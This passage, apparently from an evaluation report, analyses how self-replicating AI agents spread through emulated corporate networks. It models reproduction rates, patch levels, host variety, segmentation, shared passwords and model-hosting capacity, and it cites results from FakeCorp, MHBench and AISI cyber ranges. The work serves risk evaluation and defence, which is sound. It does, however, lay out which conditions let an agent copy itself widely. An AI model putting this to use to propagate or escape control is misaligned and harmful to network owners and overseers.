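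Fourteen attempts per week may be too many for this agent. The 996 attempts average about 66 per run. If the number of copies rose steadily to half the network on day five and to about 20 on day seven, the copies in one run were active for a combined 80 days or so. Each copy would then have made less than one attempt a day, or about six a week, which is why the table includes that value. At that rate, R would be 2.3 with every host exploitable, and the threshold would rise to an exploitable share of about 43%. Some copies probably had nothing left to attack late in the run, so early copies may have made attempts faster than this average.

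### What the formula leaves out

**Repeated attempts.** The formula gives every attempt on an exploitable host the same chance of success, but some hosts are much harder to capture than others. In FakeCorp, all 15 attempts on one web server succeeded, but only 1 of 54 succeeded on another. Suppose an agent succeeds in 39% of first attempts. If every host is equally hard and the attempts are independent, four attempts on each host will capture 86% of them. If each attempt instead has a 70% chance of success on half the hosts and 8% on the other half, the average is still 39%, but four attempts on each will capture only about 64%. The formula would then overstate how many hosts the agent would capture through repeated attempts.

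Attempts also affect one another. Replicas in FakeCorp shared the passwords they found, so a success on one host could make another easier to compromise. But some attacks appeared to damage the targeted service, so that the next replica could not exploit it. Reporting first-attempt results for each host would give a better estimate of p than a single pooled success rate, which hides these effects.

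**Time on hardened hosts.** So far τ has been the same for every host, but an agent may need more or less time to give up on a host it can't exploit. If it spends τ on an exploitable host and τₕ on a hardened one, the formula becomes:

R = s·p·L / (s·τ + (1 − s)·τₕ)

The time an agent spends on hardened hosts can change the conclusion. With one host in ten exploitable and the other values as before, R is 0.54 if both kinds of host take equally long. It rises to 1.7 if the agent gives up on a hardened host in a quarter of the time an exploitable one takes, and falls to 0.29 if it spends twice as long there. R passes 1 when the agent gives up on hardened hosts in just under half the time an exploitable one takes.

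FakeCorp can't be used to estimate τₕ because it was designed without hardened hosts. The agent had a limited number of steps for each stage of an attack, so it would eventually abandon a hopeless target. But when it missed the planted weakness, it had usually either hallucinated one that did not exist or fixated on a harmless service, so it might well use all its steps on a host with no weakness to find. Including even a few hardened hosts in a test would let an evaluator measure how long the agent takes to move on.

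**Competition for computing power.** Under the epidemic equation, twice as many copies make twice as many attempts. Growth in FakeCorp should therefore have accelerated before it levelled off, but the average curve was close to a straight line at first. One possible reason is that the shared processors running the model could handle only about ten requests at a time for each run, so additional copies may have had to wait, much as copies of Slammer competed for bandwidth. The curve could also be flatter because the easiest hosts were compromised early, or because it averages 15 runs that took off at different times.

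Infections from an early version of Code Red also grew linearly, because a programming error made every copy try the same addresses. Guan and colleagues avoided that problem by having each replica reserve its target. Whatever caused the linear growth in FakeCorp, an evaluator who fits an exponential curve to a few early points from such a test could badly overestimate later spread.

R is an average, so a small outbreak can end by chance if its first few replicas fail. The equation leaves this out because it treats the number of copies as a continuous quantity. Chance hardly mattered for Code Red. When Zou and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks among a million hosts, each starting from ten infected hosts, the infection curves never differed by more than 0.23% of the population. But emulated networks are very small, and Zou and colleagues recommend models that include chance for small systems.

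A branching process is such a model, in which each replica produces a random number of new replicas, sometimes none. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) used one in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* to describe worms and to design an automatic way of stopping them early. The same approach works for the FakeCorp figures. If each replica makes exactly 14 attempts and 20% of hosts are exploitable, R is just under 1.1. An outbreak that starts from one replica dies out about 84% of the time, even though R is above 1. Four such outbreaks would all die out about half the time, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the agent could not sustain its spread.

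An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that R is above 1 because an outbreak produced a second or third generation of copies. Those generations show only that replicas can replicate. With R at 0.54, spread always dies out eventually, but an outbreak still reaches 2.2 replicas on average, including the first, and some outbreaks grow well beyond that. With every host exploitable, by contrast, all 14 attempts by the first replica would fail in only about one in 1,000 outbreaks. Chance at the start matters most when R is near 1, which is also when an evaluator most needs to know whether R is above or below 1.

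### Palisade's simulator

Palisade's worst-case simulator, which assumes that targets never run out, produces about 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. Air and colleagues report an 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 and a range of 30 to 60 minutes per replication. Combining that rate with the midpoint of 45 minutes gives nearly the same figure as the simulator. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds of 45 minutes. If 81% of copies produce another copy in each round, the total grows by a factor of 1.81 per round, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300. This calculation is a reconstruction, and Palisade may have used other inputs.

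The next table changes one input at a time. In the last three rows, an attempt on a host that isn't exploitable also takes 45 minutes.

| Change to the inputs | Replicas after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 13,300 |
| 30 minutes per attempt | 1.5 million |
| 60 minutes per attempt | 1,200 |
| 33% success, as for Qwen3.6-27B | 96 |
| 19% success, as for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16 |
| Half of targets exploitable | 230 |
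| One target in five exploitable | 11 |
| One target in ten exploitable | 3.5 |

Time per attempt has the largest effect within the range that Palisade measured. Halving it from 60 to 30 minutes doubles the number of rounds, which multiplies the result by more than 1,000. The figure of 13,000 is therefore far more precise than the measurements justify. The epidemic equation would give a higher total, about 425,000 for the same inputs, because it counts a new copy as spreading from the moment it starts. A real copy has to complete an attempt first, so counting in rounds is more realistic when attempts are slow.

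The 81% rate also applies only to the first attacker, because the copies that Opus 4.6 installed ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If one Opus agent keeps attacking for 12 hours while its copies succeed at Qwen's 19% rate, the total is about 65. The higher figure is for a hypothetical agent that attacks as well as Opus 4.6 and can copy its own weights. Such an agent may be a reasonable worst case for planning, but Palisade did not observe one.

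The assumption of unlimited targets matters just as much. If one target in ten were exploitable, the estimate would fall from 13,300 replicas to three or four. A fixed supply of targets would also limit the total, because 13,300 replicas would need 13,300 separate servers, each with a weakness and a processor that can run the model.

The low figure of 3.5 depends on how long the agent spends on unsuitable hosts. If it could rule out each one in 5 minutes, it would need about 90 minutes to get through one exploitable host and nine others. It could then complete eight rounds in 12 hours, raising the total to about 115. Air and colleagues did not measure how long the agent takes to rule out unsuitable hosts.

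## Choosing the hosts: patch levels, variety and computing power

R depends heavily on the share of hosts that are exploitable, which evaluators set when they decide what to install on each host. The quickest method is to plant a weakness on every host, as Guan and colleagues did in FakeCorp. Even a short run then yields many useful attempts, but the exploitable share is fixed at 100%. Evaluators can instead copy the patch levels of real organisations. For this they need data on how quickly those organisations repair flaws, and they have to convert the data carefully into a number of exploitable hosts.

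### From patching data to an exploitable share

The most widely quoted figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers roughly the year to late 2025. Its patching figures track flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The 26% figure covers 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Patching declined partly because organisations had more to fix. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform.

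The 26% counts only full fixes, so the other 74% is not the share of hosts still open to attack. An organisation that patches 95 of its 100 affected servers has not fully fixed the flaw, yet only five servers remain vulnerable. An evaluator needs counts of individual machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives such counts, using more than a billion records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's study. It counts instances, each of which is one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near term. The median instance closed nine days after detection, much sooner than Verizon's 43 days for a full fix, probably because a full fix has to wait for the slowest machine.

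To estimate how many hosts are vulnerable, the evaluator has to assume how the open instances are distributed across hosts. Suppose ten flaws from the catalogue affect every host in a network, and 9% of the instances stay open. If each one stays open independently of the others, the share of hosts with at least one open flaw is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. If the open instances are all on the same neglected hosts, where all ten flaws are open, the share is 9%. The published averages fit both networks, but R would be nearly seven times higher in the first. An evaluator who draws the patch status of each flaw on each host separately from the published curve implicitly assumes independence and will build the 61% network.

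The catalogue also includes flaws that would not let an agent into a machine. Some only help an attacker who can already run commands on it, and others are in software that the rest of the network can't reach. Counting every open instance as a way in would overstate the exploitable share.

Patching data also miss many weaknesses. Guan and colleagues' inventory lists 18 of the 33 hosts in FakeCorp with no published software flaw among their planted weaknesses. They had faults such as default passwords, missing access checks or unsafe permissions, which no software update would repair. Such faults can last longer than unpatched flaws. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and permission errors in their cloud accounts. An exploitable share based only on the catalogue would therefore be too low for an agent that can use these faults.

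Patch levels also vary with the kind of software. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives the percentage of affected machines that organisations had not fixed in each product category. Development tools had the highest percentage, followed by virtualisation software and remote-management software, and nearly all categories were above 50%. A test network with several development servers should therefore have more unpatched hosts than one made up mostly of office computers. Tenable and Qualys both sell products for managing vulnerabilities and use their posts to argue for buying them. Their data come from organisations that already scan their machines, so organisations that don't scan could have a larger share of unpatched machines.

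Scans of the whole internet are another source, but they cover only machines that respond to outside connections, such as web servers and routers. Most of the machines a worm could reach inside an office don't appear in these scans. The best data for a forecast would come from an internal scan of the kind of network in question. Without one, an evaluator can at least run the test with two or three different proportions of exploitable machines and report how the result changes.

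### Why weak hosts cluster

Patch levels cluster because organisations rarely manage machines one by one. One team often looks after hundreds of computers, sets them up from the same disk image and updates them on the same schedule. If an update fails or the team postpones it, the whole group stays exposed. A forgotten server misses every update, so it accumulates many unpatched flaws.

Abbasi reports that a minority of organisations also patch consistently faster than the rest, because they fix the flaws that attackers are likely to use before CISA lists them. Organisations dealt with 12.1% of instances before listing in 2025. CISO Platform reports that even strong programmes leave 60% to 70% of instances open after seven days. How well an organisation patches would therefore matter less for an agent that uses a flaw in its first week than for one that relies on older flaws.

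A test network with an average patch level may not resemble either a well-patched organisation or a badly patched one. The FakeCorp agent, for example, makes 14 attempts per replica. If 20% of hosts are exploitable in every organisation, its R is about 1.1 in all of them. If 5% of hosts are exploitable in half of the organisations and 35% in the other half, the average is still 20%, but R is about 0.27 in the first half, where spread dies out quickly, and 1.9 in the second, where it can grow. An evaluator would therefore learn more from testing one well-patched and one badly patched network than from testing two average ones.

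Clusters of exploitable hosts also matter if replicas attack nearby hosts first. Suppose 20 of 100 hosts are exploitable, and 15 of the 20 are in one department of 25 machines. A replica in that department that attacks only its neighbours finds about 60% of them exploitable. R within the department is then about 3.3 at first, but it soon falls as the 15 hosts run out. If the same 20 hosts were scattered at random across the network, this early local spread would be smaller. If replicas choose targets at random from all 100 hosts, the location of the exploitable ones makes no difference.

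### Planted and naturally aged weaknesses

Evaluators who plant the weaknesses know which one the agent should find on each host. Guan and colleagues needed this knowledge to report how often the agent identified the right weakness. It also let them separate failures to find a weakness from failures to exploit it.

A planted weakness still needs checking. A set-up error made one FakeCorp host impossible for the agent to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs, so Guan and colleagues based its success rate on the other five. One unusable host in 33 hardly changes the average spread, but the same error could substantially change the result in a network with only three or four exploitable hosts. Evaluators can catch such errors by having a person or a script test each planted weakness before every run.

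Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones. A test machine often has only an operating system and one vulnerable service, whereas a working server may have years of added software and files. More services would have given the FakeCorp agent more chances to fixate on a harmless one. Many of the planted flaws were also well known, with public attack code that probably appeared in the model's training data. On two hosts the researchers supplied the login, so the agent only had to gain higher privileges. It did so in 87.5% of attempts on the Linux host and 12.5% on the Windows host.

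Planting weaknesses can also make an agent spread less than it would on a real network, because each host usually gets only one intended route. On 22 of the 33 FakeCorp hosts, that route had two stages, getting in and then gaining full control. A server that nobody has updated for years would often have several routes. If each of three independent routes worked 40% of the time, an agent that tried them all would succeed 78% of the time. The gain would be smaller for an agent that runs out of steps before trying all three.

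A test network overstates spread if every host is exploitable, and understates it if each host has too few routes in. The two errors partly cancel, but the share of exploitable hosts usually matters more. With a weakness on every host, a 39% success rate and 14 attempts per replica, R (the average number of new replicas each replica creates) is about 5.4. If only 20% of hosts in a real network were exploitable, but extra routes doubled the success rate on those hosts to 78%, R would be 2.2.

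Letting hosts age avoids some of these problems. The evaluator installs software as it was on a chosen date and applies only the updates that a real organisation applied. Neglected hosts end up with several flaws and well-kept hosts with few or none, without anyone deciding which flaws the agent should find. But this leaves the evaluator without a definitive list of exploitable flaws. A scanner can infer from a version number that a flaw is present without showing that it is exploitable in that configuration, so human testers may have to attack the hosts first to establish what share of them are exploitable. Ageing also doesn't create the bad passwords and careless permissions that administrators introduce, so the evaluator still has to plant those.

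The most practical choice is probably a mixture in which most hosts age naturally, a few have planted configuration errors, and others are fully patched. Liu and colleagues took a step in this direction by including services without vulnerabilities in AgentCyberRange.

The exploitable share also depends on the date, because researchers keep finding new flaws in old software. Guan and colleagues set up three hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026. One flaw affects nearly all major versions of Linux released since 2017, and attackers exploited another within 10 hours of its disclosure. A Linux server that was fully updated in March could therefore be exploitable by May without any change to it.

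The agent gained full control of these three hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. Its success rate on the other 30 hosts was 32%, although repeated failures on a few hard hosts lowered that figure. The agent could look up exploit instructions for two of the three flaws in a single document. It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on the hosts with those two flaws, and in 13 of 27 on the third host. These results show that a small model can turn recent instructions into a working attack, but not that it could work out the attack from a bare announcement.

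An evaluator has to choose both the date of the hosts' last software update and the date of the newest information the agent can read. If the information is a month newer than the updates, the test represents an organisation that is a month behind on updates. If the agent has only older information, it may miss flaws that a real attacker could look up, and the test would then underestimate spread.

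### Variety among hosts

Security researchers have long argued that a network of identical computers is fragile. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report that the security expert Dan Geer co-wrote, warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same worms at the same time. It recommended avoiding monocultures, which are populations of machines that all run the same software.

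O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, turned that idea into a method for a whole network. Their algorithms assign software packages to machines much as a map-maker assigns colours to countries, so that neighbours tend to differ. They aimed to stop an attacker from using a single attack to spread from machine to machine through the network. O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) found that even random assignment raises the epidemic threshold, which is how infectious an attack must be before it can spread, and that careful assignment raises it further.

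A worm with one exploit can infect every host if they all run the package it exploits, but only a quarter of them if they are split evenly among that package and three others. R therefore falls to a quarter as well. A worm with R = 3 in the monoculture would have R = 0.75 in the mixed network and would die out.

An agent can attack all four packages, with a different chance of success on each. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the fractions of hosts that run each package, and p₁, p₂ and so on the agent's chances of producing a replica on them, with zero for a package it cannot exploit. If every attempt takes the same time, then:

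R = (L/τ)(f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …)

A worm with one exploit has only one nonzero term in the bracket, but for an agent the bracket is its average chance of success across the whole network. Suppose an agent's chances against four equally common packages are 60%, 50%, 30% and 20%, which average 40%. Replacing a monoculture of the first package with an even mixture of all four reduces the agent's R by a third, but replacing a monoculture of the last package with that mixture doubles it. Variety still prevents the worst case, in which every host runs the package the agent attacks best, but it no longer guarantees a lower R.

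In FakeCorp, each published flaw was on only one host, so a conventional worm with an exploit for any one of them would have compromised at most one machine. The agent compromised 23.1 machines on average. The monoculture argument depends on the attacker having only a few exploits, and an agent is not limited in that way.

The agent's success still varied with the type of host and attack. Once it had identified the weakness, it gained full control in 72% of cases where it had to raise a user's rights on Linux, and in 63% where the weakness was in a network service. The rates were between 34% and 49% for web applications, Windows hosts and attacks with stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many examples of attacks on Linux services, but had to guess the structure of each web application from the application's responses and was less familiar with Windows commands.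 They also suggest that password attacks depended on whether the agent had already found the right password elsewhere.

The next table counts failures to identify the weakness too, by averaging the success rates that Guan and colleagues give for individual hosts.

| Type of weakness | Hosts | Average rate of gaining full control | Hardest and easiest host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a user's rights on Linux | 4 | 68% | 33% and 88% |
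| Network services | 10 | 56% | 23% and 88% |
| Web applications | 14 | 43% | 2% and 100% |
| Stolen passwords | 2 | 29% | 24% and 34% |
| Raising a user's rights on Windows | 3 | 28% | 13% and 38% |

The range among web applications is wider than the gap between any two types, so a different set of 14 could easily have produced a much higher or lower average. The two lowest averages come from only five hosts, so they are weak evidence about Windows or stolen passwords in general. An evaluator who wants results by type needs many more hosts of each type.

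FakeCorp's mix of operating systems may also have inflated spread relative to an ordinary office. Only four of its 33 hosts ran Windows, all of them server versions, while many offices consist largely of Windows desktops and laptops. The agent's average success rate was about 27% on the four Windows hosts and 51% on the 29 Linux hosts. In a network that was 70% Windows, the same rates would give an overall average of 34%, compared with 48% in FakeCorp. However, four servers are weak evidence of how the agent would fare on a modern laptop.

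FakeCorp's variety may also have had the opposite effect, leading Guan and colleagues to underestimate how fast their agent would move through a uniform office. Such an office might have 60 laptops set up identically, and an agent that had worked out how to take over one could reuse the attack on the other 59. If the first took 24 hours and each later one took two, a single replica would need 142 hours for all 60, instead of 1,440 if it had to start afresh each time. FakeCorp had almost no duplicate hosts, so the test could not measure this speed-up. An evaluator can measure it by including a few groups of identical hosts and timing the attack on each host in turn.

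Variety can exist within a single product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft planned to scramble parts of the code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. Scrambling can prevent an attack that relies on a program's exact layout from working on every copy. It has no effect on default passwords, and more than half of FakeCorp's hosts had only non-technical weaknesses like these or errors in configuration and custom applications.

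Unusual hosts can also stop an agent after it has gained control. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the model repeatedly made errors when installing its software on stripped-down systems or without an internet connection, which is why the researchers built their replication tools. No tool worked on every system, so the model still had to repair failed installations. In one case, a container lacked a security certificate that the researchers had installed on its host. The agent diagnosed the problem and obtained the packages another way.

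The connected devices in FakeCorp were probably too easy in this respect. The printer, camera, gateway and sensor were all virtual machines running a small but standard version of Linux, and the agent gained full control of them in an average of 64% of attempts. A real camera may have an unusual processor, little memory and no way to install packages. An agent might take control of such a device but be unable to run a copy of itself there, even one that uses a model running elsewhere. Evaluators should therefore report control and replication separately for devices, or use the manufacturers' own firmware where an emulator can run it.

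### Hosts that can run the model

A replica also needs a language model. The one in FakeCorp ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary office computers don't have. Guan and colleagues designated five of the 33 hosts (15%) as having such a processor.

To show that suitable processors are common, the paper estimates from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them large enough. Dividing the paper's revenue total of $472 billion by its prices of $25,000 to $40,000 gives 12 to 19 million, still a very large number. But this total is a poor guide to an average office, because cloud companies and research centres keep many of the processors together in a few buildings, and most other networks could have none. A share of 15% is more realistic for a research laboratory than for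 a hospital or a law firm. Smaller models would change this, as Anthropic's test with Android devices was meant to suggest.

None of the five designated hosts had a physical graphics processor during the 15 main runs. Guan and colleagues wanted to run all 15 networks at once but had only 30 processors, so they used the shared pool. Twenty of the processors could each handle about six requests at a time and the other ten about three, for a total of 150, or ten per network. When the agent captured one of the designated hosts, it launched extra replicas there but did not have to start a model.

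The pool made spread look faster mainly early in a run. An attacker who began with one of the slower processors could handle three requests at a time, compared with the pool's ten. That would be enough for the first few replicas, but later ones would have to wait until the agent captured another processor. By the end of the week, the captured hosts could have provided about as much capacity as the pool, or somewhat more. In runs where all five designated hosts worked, the agent took control of about 4.3 of them on average, judging by the results for each host. If it could start a model on 69% of those, it would have had about three model servers, enough to handle between 9 and 18 requests at a time.

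The 69% comes from a separate test on hosts with real processors. Guan and colleagues gave the agent full administrative access to the five hosts and asked it to install itself, start the model and launch a replica that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. Ordinary replication, which relied on a model running elsewhere, succeeded in 93.8% of the same cases. The researchers attribute most of the difference to configuring the software that runs the model, and they think better packaging would close much of the gap.

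The pool also hid a possible point of failure, the first machine. Each replica sent its requests back through its chain of parent replicas to the first machine, and the answers returned the same way. Removing that machine would have cut every replica off from the model. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to other captured processors if that happened, and they argue that it has no single point of failure. The main runs could not test that claim because no captured host was running a model.

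When processors are scarce, replicas spend part of their time waiting. If 20 replicas each always have one request to make and the processors can handle ten at once, the replicas can work at half speed at most. In an office whose only suitable processor handles six requests at once, they would work at 30% of full speed, and R would fall to 30% of its value if replicas survived as long as before. An evaluator who gives every replica unlimited access to a fast model removes this limit and inflates the measured spread. Unlimited access may suit a forecast about an attacker with plenty of rented processors, provided the replicas can reach them from inside the network.

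### A worked inventory of 100 hosts

The inventory below applies these choices to an imaginary office. The numbers of hosts and exploitable hosts are assumptions, which an evaluator would replace with the results of an internal scan. The success rates are averages from the most similar FakeCorp hosts.

| Group | Hosts | Exploitable | Chance of gaining full control of an exploitable host, per attempt |
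|---|---|---|---|
| Windows laptops and desktops, identical set-up | 60 | 6 | 27% |
| Windows servers | 12 | 2 | 27% |
| Linux web servers | 10 | 3 | 43% |
| Other Linux servers | 8 | 2 | 56% |
| Printers, cameras and other devices | 9 | 4 | 64% |
| Workstation that can run the model | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 43% on average |

Multiplying the number of exploitable hosts in each group by the success rate and adding the results gives 7.7. An attempt on a host chosen at random from the 100 therefore gains control 7.7% of the time. If 88% of captured hosts then get a working copy, as in FakeCorp, each attempt produces 0.068 replicas on average. If each replica makes 14 attempts, R is 0.95, just below the threshold.

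The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the inventory | R |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| All 60 laptops and desktops are fully patched | 0.75 |
| All 60 laptops and desktops have the same weakness | 2.7 |
| The agent can control devices but not copy itself to them | 0.63 |
| Every host has a planted weakness | 4.3 |

The second and third rows show the effect of clustering. The 60 laptops and desktops have the same set-up, so it would be more realistic for nearly all or nearly none of them to be exploitable than for exactly six. If all 60 are vulnerable one-tenth of the time and none are vulnerable the rest of the time, R still averages 0.95, but spread can sustain itself only when all 60 are vulnerable, which a single test with six vulnerable machines would miss.

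Computing power matters little while R is below 1, because there are rarely more than a few replicas. It matters more when every host has a weakness. If the model can run on only one workstation, 20 replicas sharing six requests would reduce R from 4.3 to about 1.3, before allowing for the hosts they have already taken.

Sparse networks like this one are slow to test. If the first replica makes one attempt a day, it has a 61% chance of producing no copies in its first week. Most seven-day runs would therefore show little or no spread, even if the agent could eventually reach several hosts. The evaluator can run the test for longer or repeat it from different starting hosts. Planting more weaknesses would give quicker results, but those results would apply to a different network.

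## Laying out the network: reachability, credentials and everyday activity

The estimate for the 100-host office assumed that a replica could attack any host directly, as in a flat network. Many organisations prevent this by dividing their networks into segments, for example one for office computers and one for servers, with firewalls that allow only certain connections between them. To move between segments, an agent has to find a connection the firewall allows or capture a gateway, a host that can reach both segments.

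### Flat and segmented layouts

Guan and colleagues call their flat network a worst case because a foothold on one host exposed all the others. They recommend dividing networks into very small segments, so that each captured host can reach few others, and checking a user's identity and permissions at every request. FakeCorp had neither protection, so its results can't show how much either would slow the worm.

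The flat layout also made it easy for copies to reserve targets and share passwords. Firewalls could cut some copies off from the rest, and those copies would repeat each other's work and miss passwords that others had found.

Suppose the 33 hosts are split into three segments of 11. The agent starts with access to the first segment, where one gateway leads to the second, and one gateway there leads to the third. Each host the agent can reach falls with probability 0.62, roughly the share of FakeCorp that ended up with a copy. A flat network would lose 33 × 0.62, or 20.5 hosts on average. In the segmented network, the agent takes 11 × 0.62 = 6.82 hosts on average in each segment it can enter, but it enters the second only if one gateway falls and the third only if both do:

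6.82 × (1 + 0.62 + 0.62²) = 13.7

Segmentation therefore reduces the expected spread by a third, from about 20 hosts to about 14. The calculation assumes that capturing one host makes no other easier or harder to capture, and that gateways are no harder to capture than other hosts. The first assumption fails if both gateways run the same software, because an agent that captured one could probably capture the other. If the agent always captured both gateways or neither, the expected spread would be 15.3 hosts.

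The figure of 13.7 also doesn't account for the delay in reaching each segment. In FakeCorp, copies could attack every host for up to seven days, but in this segmented network they can't attack a segment until they compromise its gateway. If each host has a constant daily chance of being compromised once the agent can reach it, set so that 62% are compromised within a week, the expected number of compromised hosts drops to about 10.

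Segmentation also makes results vary more between runs. Lost time aside, the agent fails to get past the first gateway in 38% of runs and ends up with about six hosts. In another 38%, it gets past both gateways and ends up with about 21. Only the remaining quarter of runs end near the average. An evaluator would need about 90 runs to estimate that average as precisely as 15 runs would in the flat network.

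The next table varies the gateways, again without counting lost time.

| Way into each further segment | Expected hosts captured |
|---|---|
| Open to every host (flat network) | 20.5 |
| Any of three gateways | 19.4 |
| Any of two gateways | 17.6 |
| One gateway | 13.7 |
| One hardened gateway, which falls with probability 0.2 | 8.0 |

A diagram of a segmented network is of little use unless the reader also knows how many gateways there are and how hard they are to capture, because three easily captured gateways make the network almost flat.

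Small networks also understate the effect of segmentation. If 100 such segments formed a line, with one gateway between neighbours, the agent would capture about 18 of the 1,100 hosts on average, compared with 682 in a flat network. From each segment it enters, the agent reaches an average of 0.62 new ones, so the spread stops after two or three segments. If each segment had gateways to two new segments, the average would be 1.24 and the spread could continue.

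The reproduction number R can fail to reflect any of this. Early in a run, a replica in an 11-host segment is as likely to find an exploitable target as one in a flat network, so R starts out about the same in both. The values diverge only when the segment runs out of new hosts. For a segmented network, an evaluator should also report how many new segments became reachable from each captured segment.

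### Passwords and sessions as connections

A network diagram shows which hosts can exchange traffic, but not which logins work where. If two servers share an administrator password, an agent that finds it on one can enter the other without exploiting a software flaw. An administrator who logs in to a workstation may leave a session open, which an agent controlling that workstation may be able to use. Shared passwords and open sessions can let an agent move between network segments if the firewall allows logins from one to the other.

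The 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax shows that a single file of logins can give attackers access to many hosts. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Incalmo* that the attackers entered two web servers through a published flaw and found unencrypted logins on one of them. They used the logins to reach database servers elsewhere in the network and took data from 48 databases. Patching the database servers would not have stopped them, because the logins were valid.

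A shared password can change R abruptly during a run. In the 100-host office, with 18 exploitable hosts, R was 0.95. Suppose all 60 laptops and desktops have the same administrator password, the agent can get it from any one it captures, and it works in 90% of attempts on the others. R would jump to about 7.4 as soon as the agent captured one of the 60, even though only six of them have an exploitable weakness. If the first replica starts on another kind of host, about 43% of outbreaks would reach one of these machines. The rest would die out, and an evaluator who saw only those runs would conclude that the network was safe.

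Evaluators can create or remove such links by accident. Building every virtual machine from one template may leave the same maintenance account on all of them, which makes spread too easy. Giving each machine its own random password makes spread too hard by removing links a working office would probably have. To avoid both errors, evaluators can draw a second map showing which logins each host holds and where each login works.

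### Incalmo and its 40 networks

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. A program generated 30 of them, each with two to four segments of 7 to 15 hosts, and connected the segments at random. It then planted exposed logins or software flaws along a route to each target host, and a checker confirmed that every route worked. The researchers designed the other ten networks by hand, modelling some on real breaches. The table describes four of these ten.

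| Layout | Hosts | How an attacker can move |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax copy | 50 | A file on one of two web servers holds logins for 48 databases in another segment |
| Chain | 25 | Each host holds a login for another |
| Star | 25 | All hosts share one segment, and each has a weakness that lets an attacker run commands |
| Dumbbell | 30 | Each of 15 web servers holds a login for a different database in another segment |

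The star layout is the closest to FakeCorp. If an agent had a 62% chance of capturing each host, it would capture 15.5 of the star's 25 hosts on average, but only 1.6 in a 25-host chain that it entered at one end, because the first failure in a chain ends the run. A valid login should work far more often than 62% of the time. At 95% per host, the averages would be 23.8 for the star and 13.7 for the chain, which is still a large gap.

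The system that Singer and colleagues tested, also called Incalmo, uses a language model to choose tasks, such as scanning a segment or moving to another host, and ordinary programs to carry them out. With Claude Sonnet 4, it captured at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier system, which had the same model write its own commands, did so in 3 of the 40. When the researchers removed Incalmo's high-level tasks and left only small, predefined actions, it failed with all ten models they tried, in each of ten networks. So an agent can fail in a segmented network because of its harness, and the same model might do much better with a different one.

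The figure of 37 is a generous measure of reach, because finding one target in any of a network's five trials, each up to 75 minutes long, counted as success. Even with all five trials combined, Incalmo found every target in only nine networks. In some runs it stopped after a single target. Evaluators of self-propagation should count the hosts captured in each run and make sure the instructions don't let the agent stop early.

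The three failures came from the layout. In those networks, the agent had to scan once from outside to find vulnerable web servers and again from inside to find a vulnerable database server. Singer and colleagues concluded that the system didn't seem to account for how a scan can give different results from different places in a network. This weakness could not have shown up in FakeCorp's flat network. Guan and colleagues' replicas might do better, since each one starts by scanning the local network around its host. But each new replica inherits a list of remaining targets from its parent, and in a segmented network that list could be wrong for the replica's new position.

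MHBench restricts traffic between network segments less than many real networks do. Where the program connected two segments, it allowed all traffic in both directions, while a real firewall might allow only web requests in one direction. The networks also had no defenders. Singer and colleagues call the networks a best effort, because organisations consider the details of their own networks sensitive and publish little about them. They measured how far one attacker's control extended, but not whether independent copies could keep the attack going.

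### "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy

AISI has instead built a few cyber ranges with long attack routes. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a move from adapted public hacking puzzles to custom ranges with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first scans to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

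AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, a difference between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

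The number of steps an agent completes is a poor measure of how many hosts it captured. A step might be finding a password or reading a file, so 22 steps could involve many hosts or only a few. AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alert. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had that access.

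Long routes through a segmented network also limit what evaluators can learn about the later segments, because only agents that get through the early ones reach them. In "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators can test the later segments directly by starting some runs there, as long as they report those runs separately.

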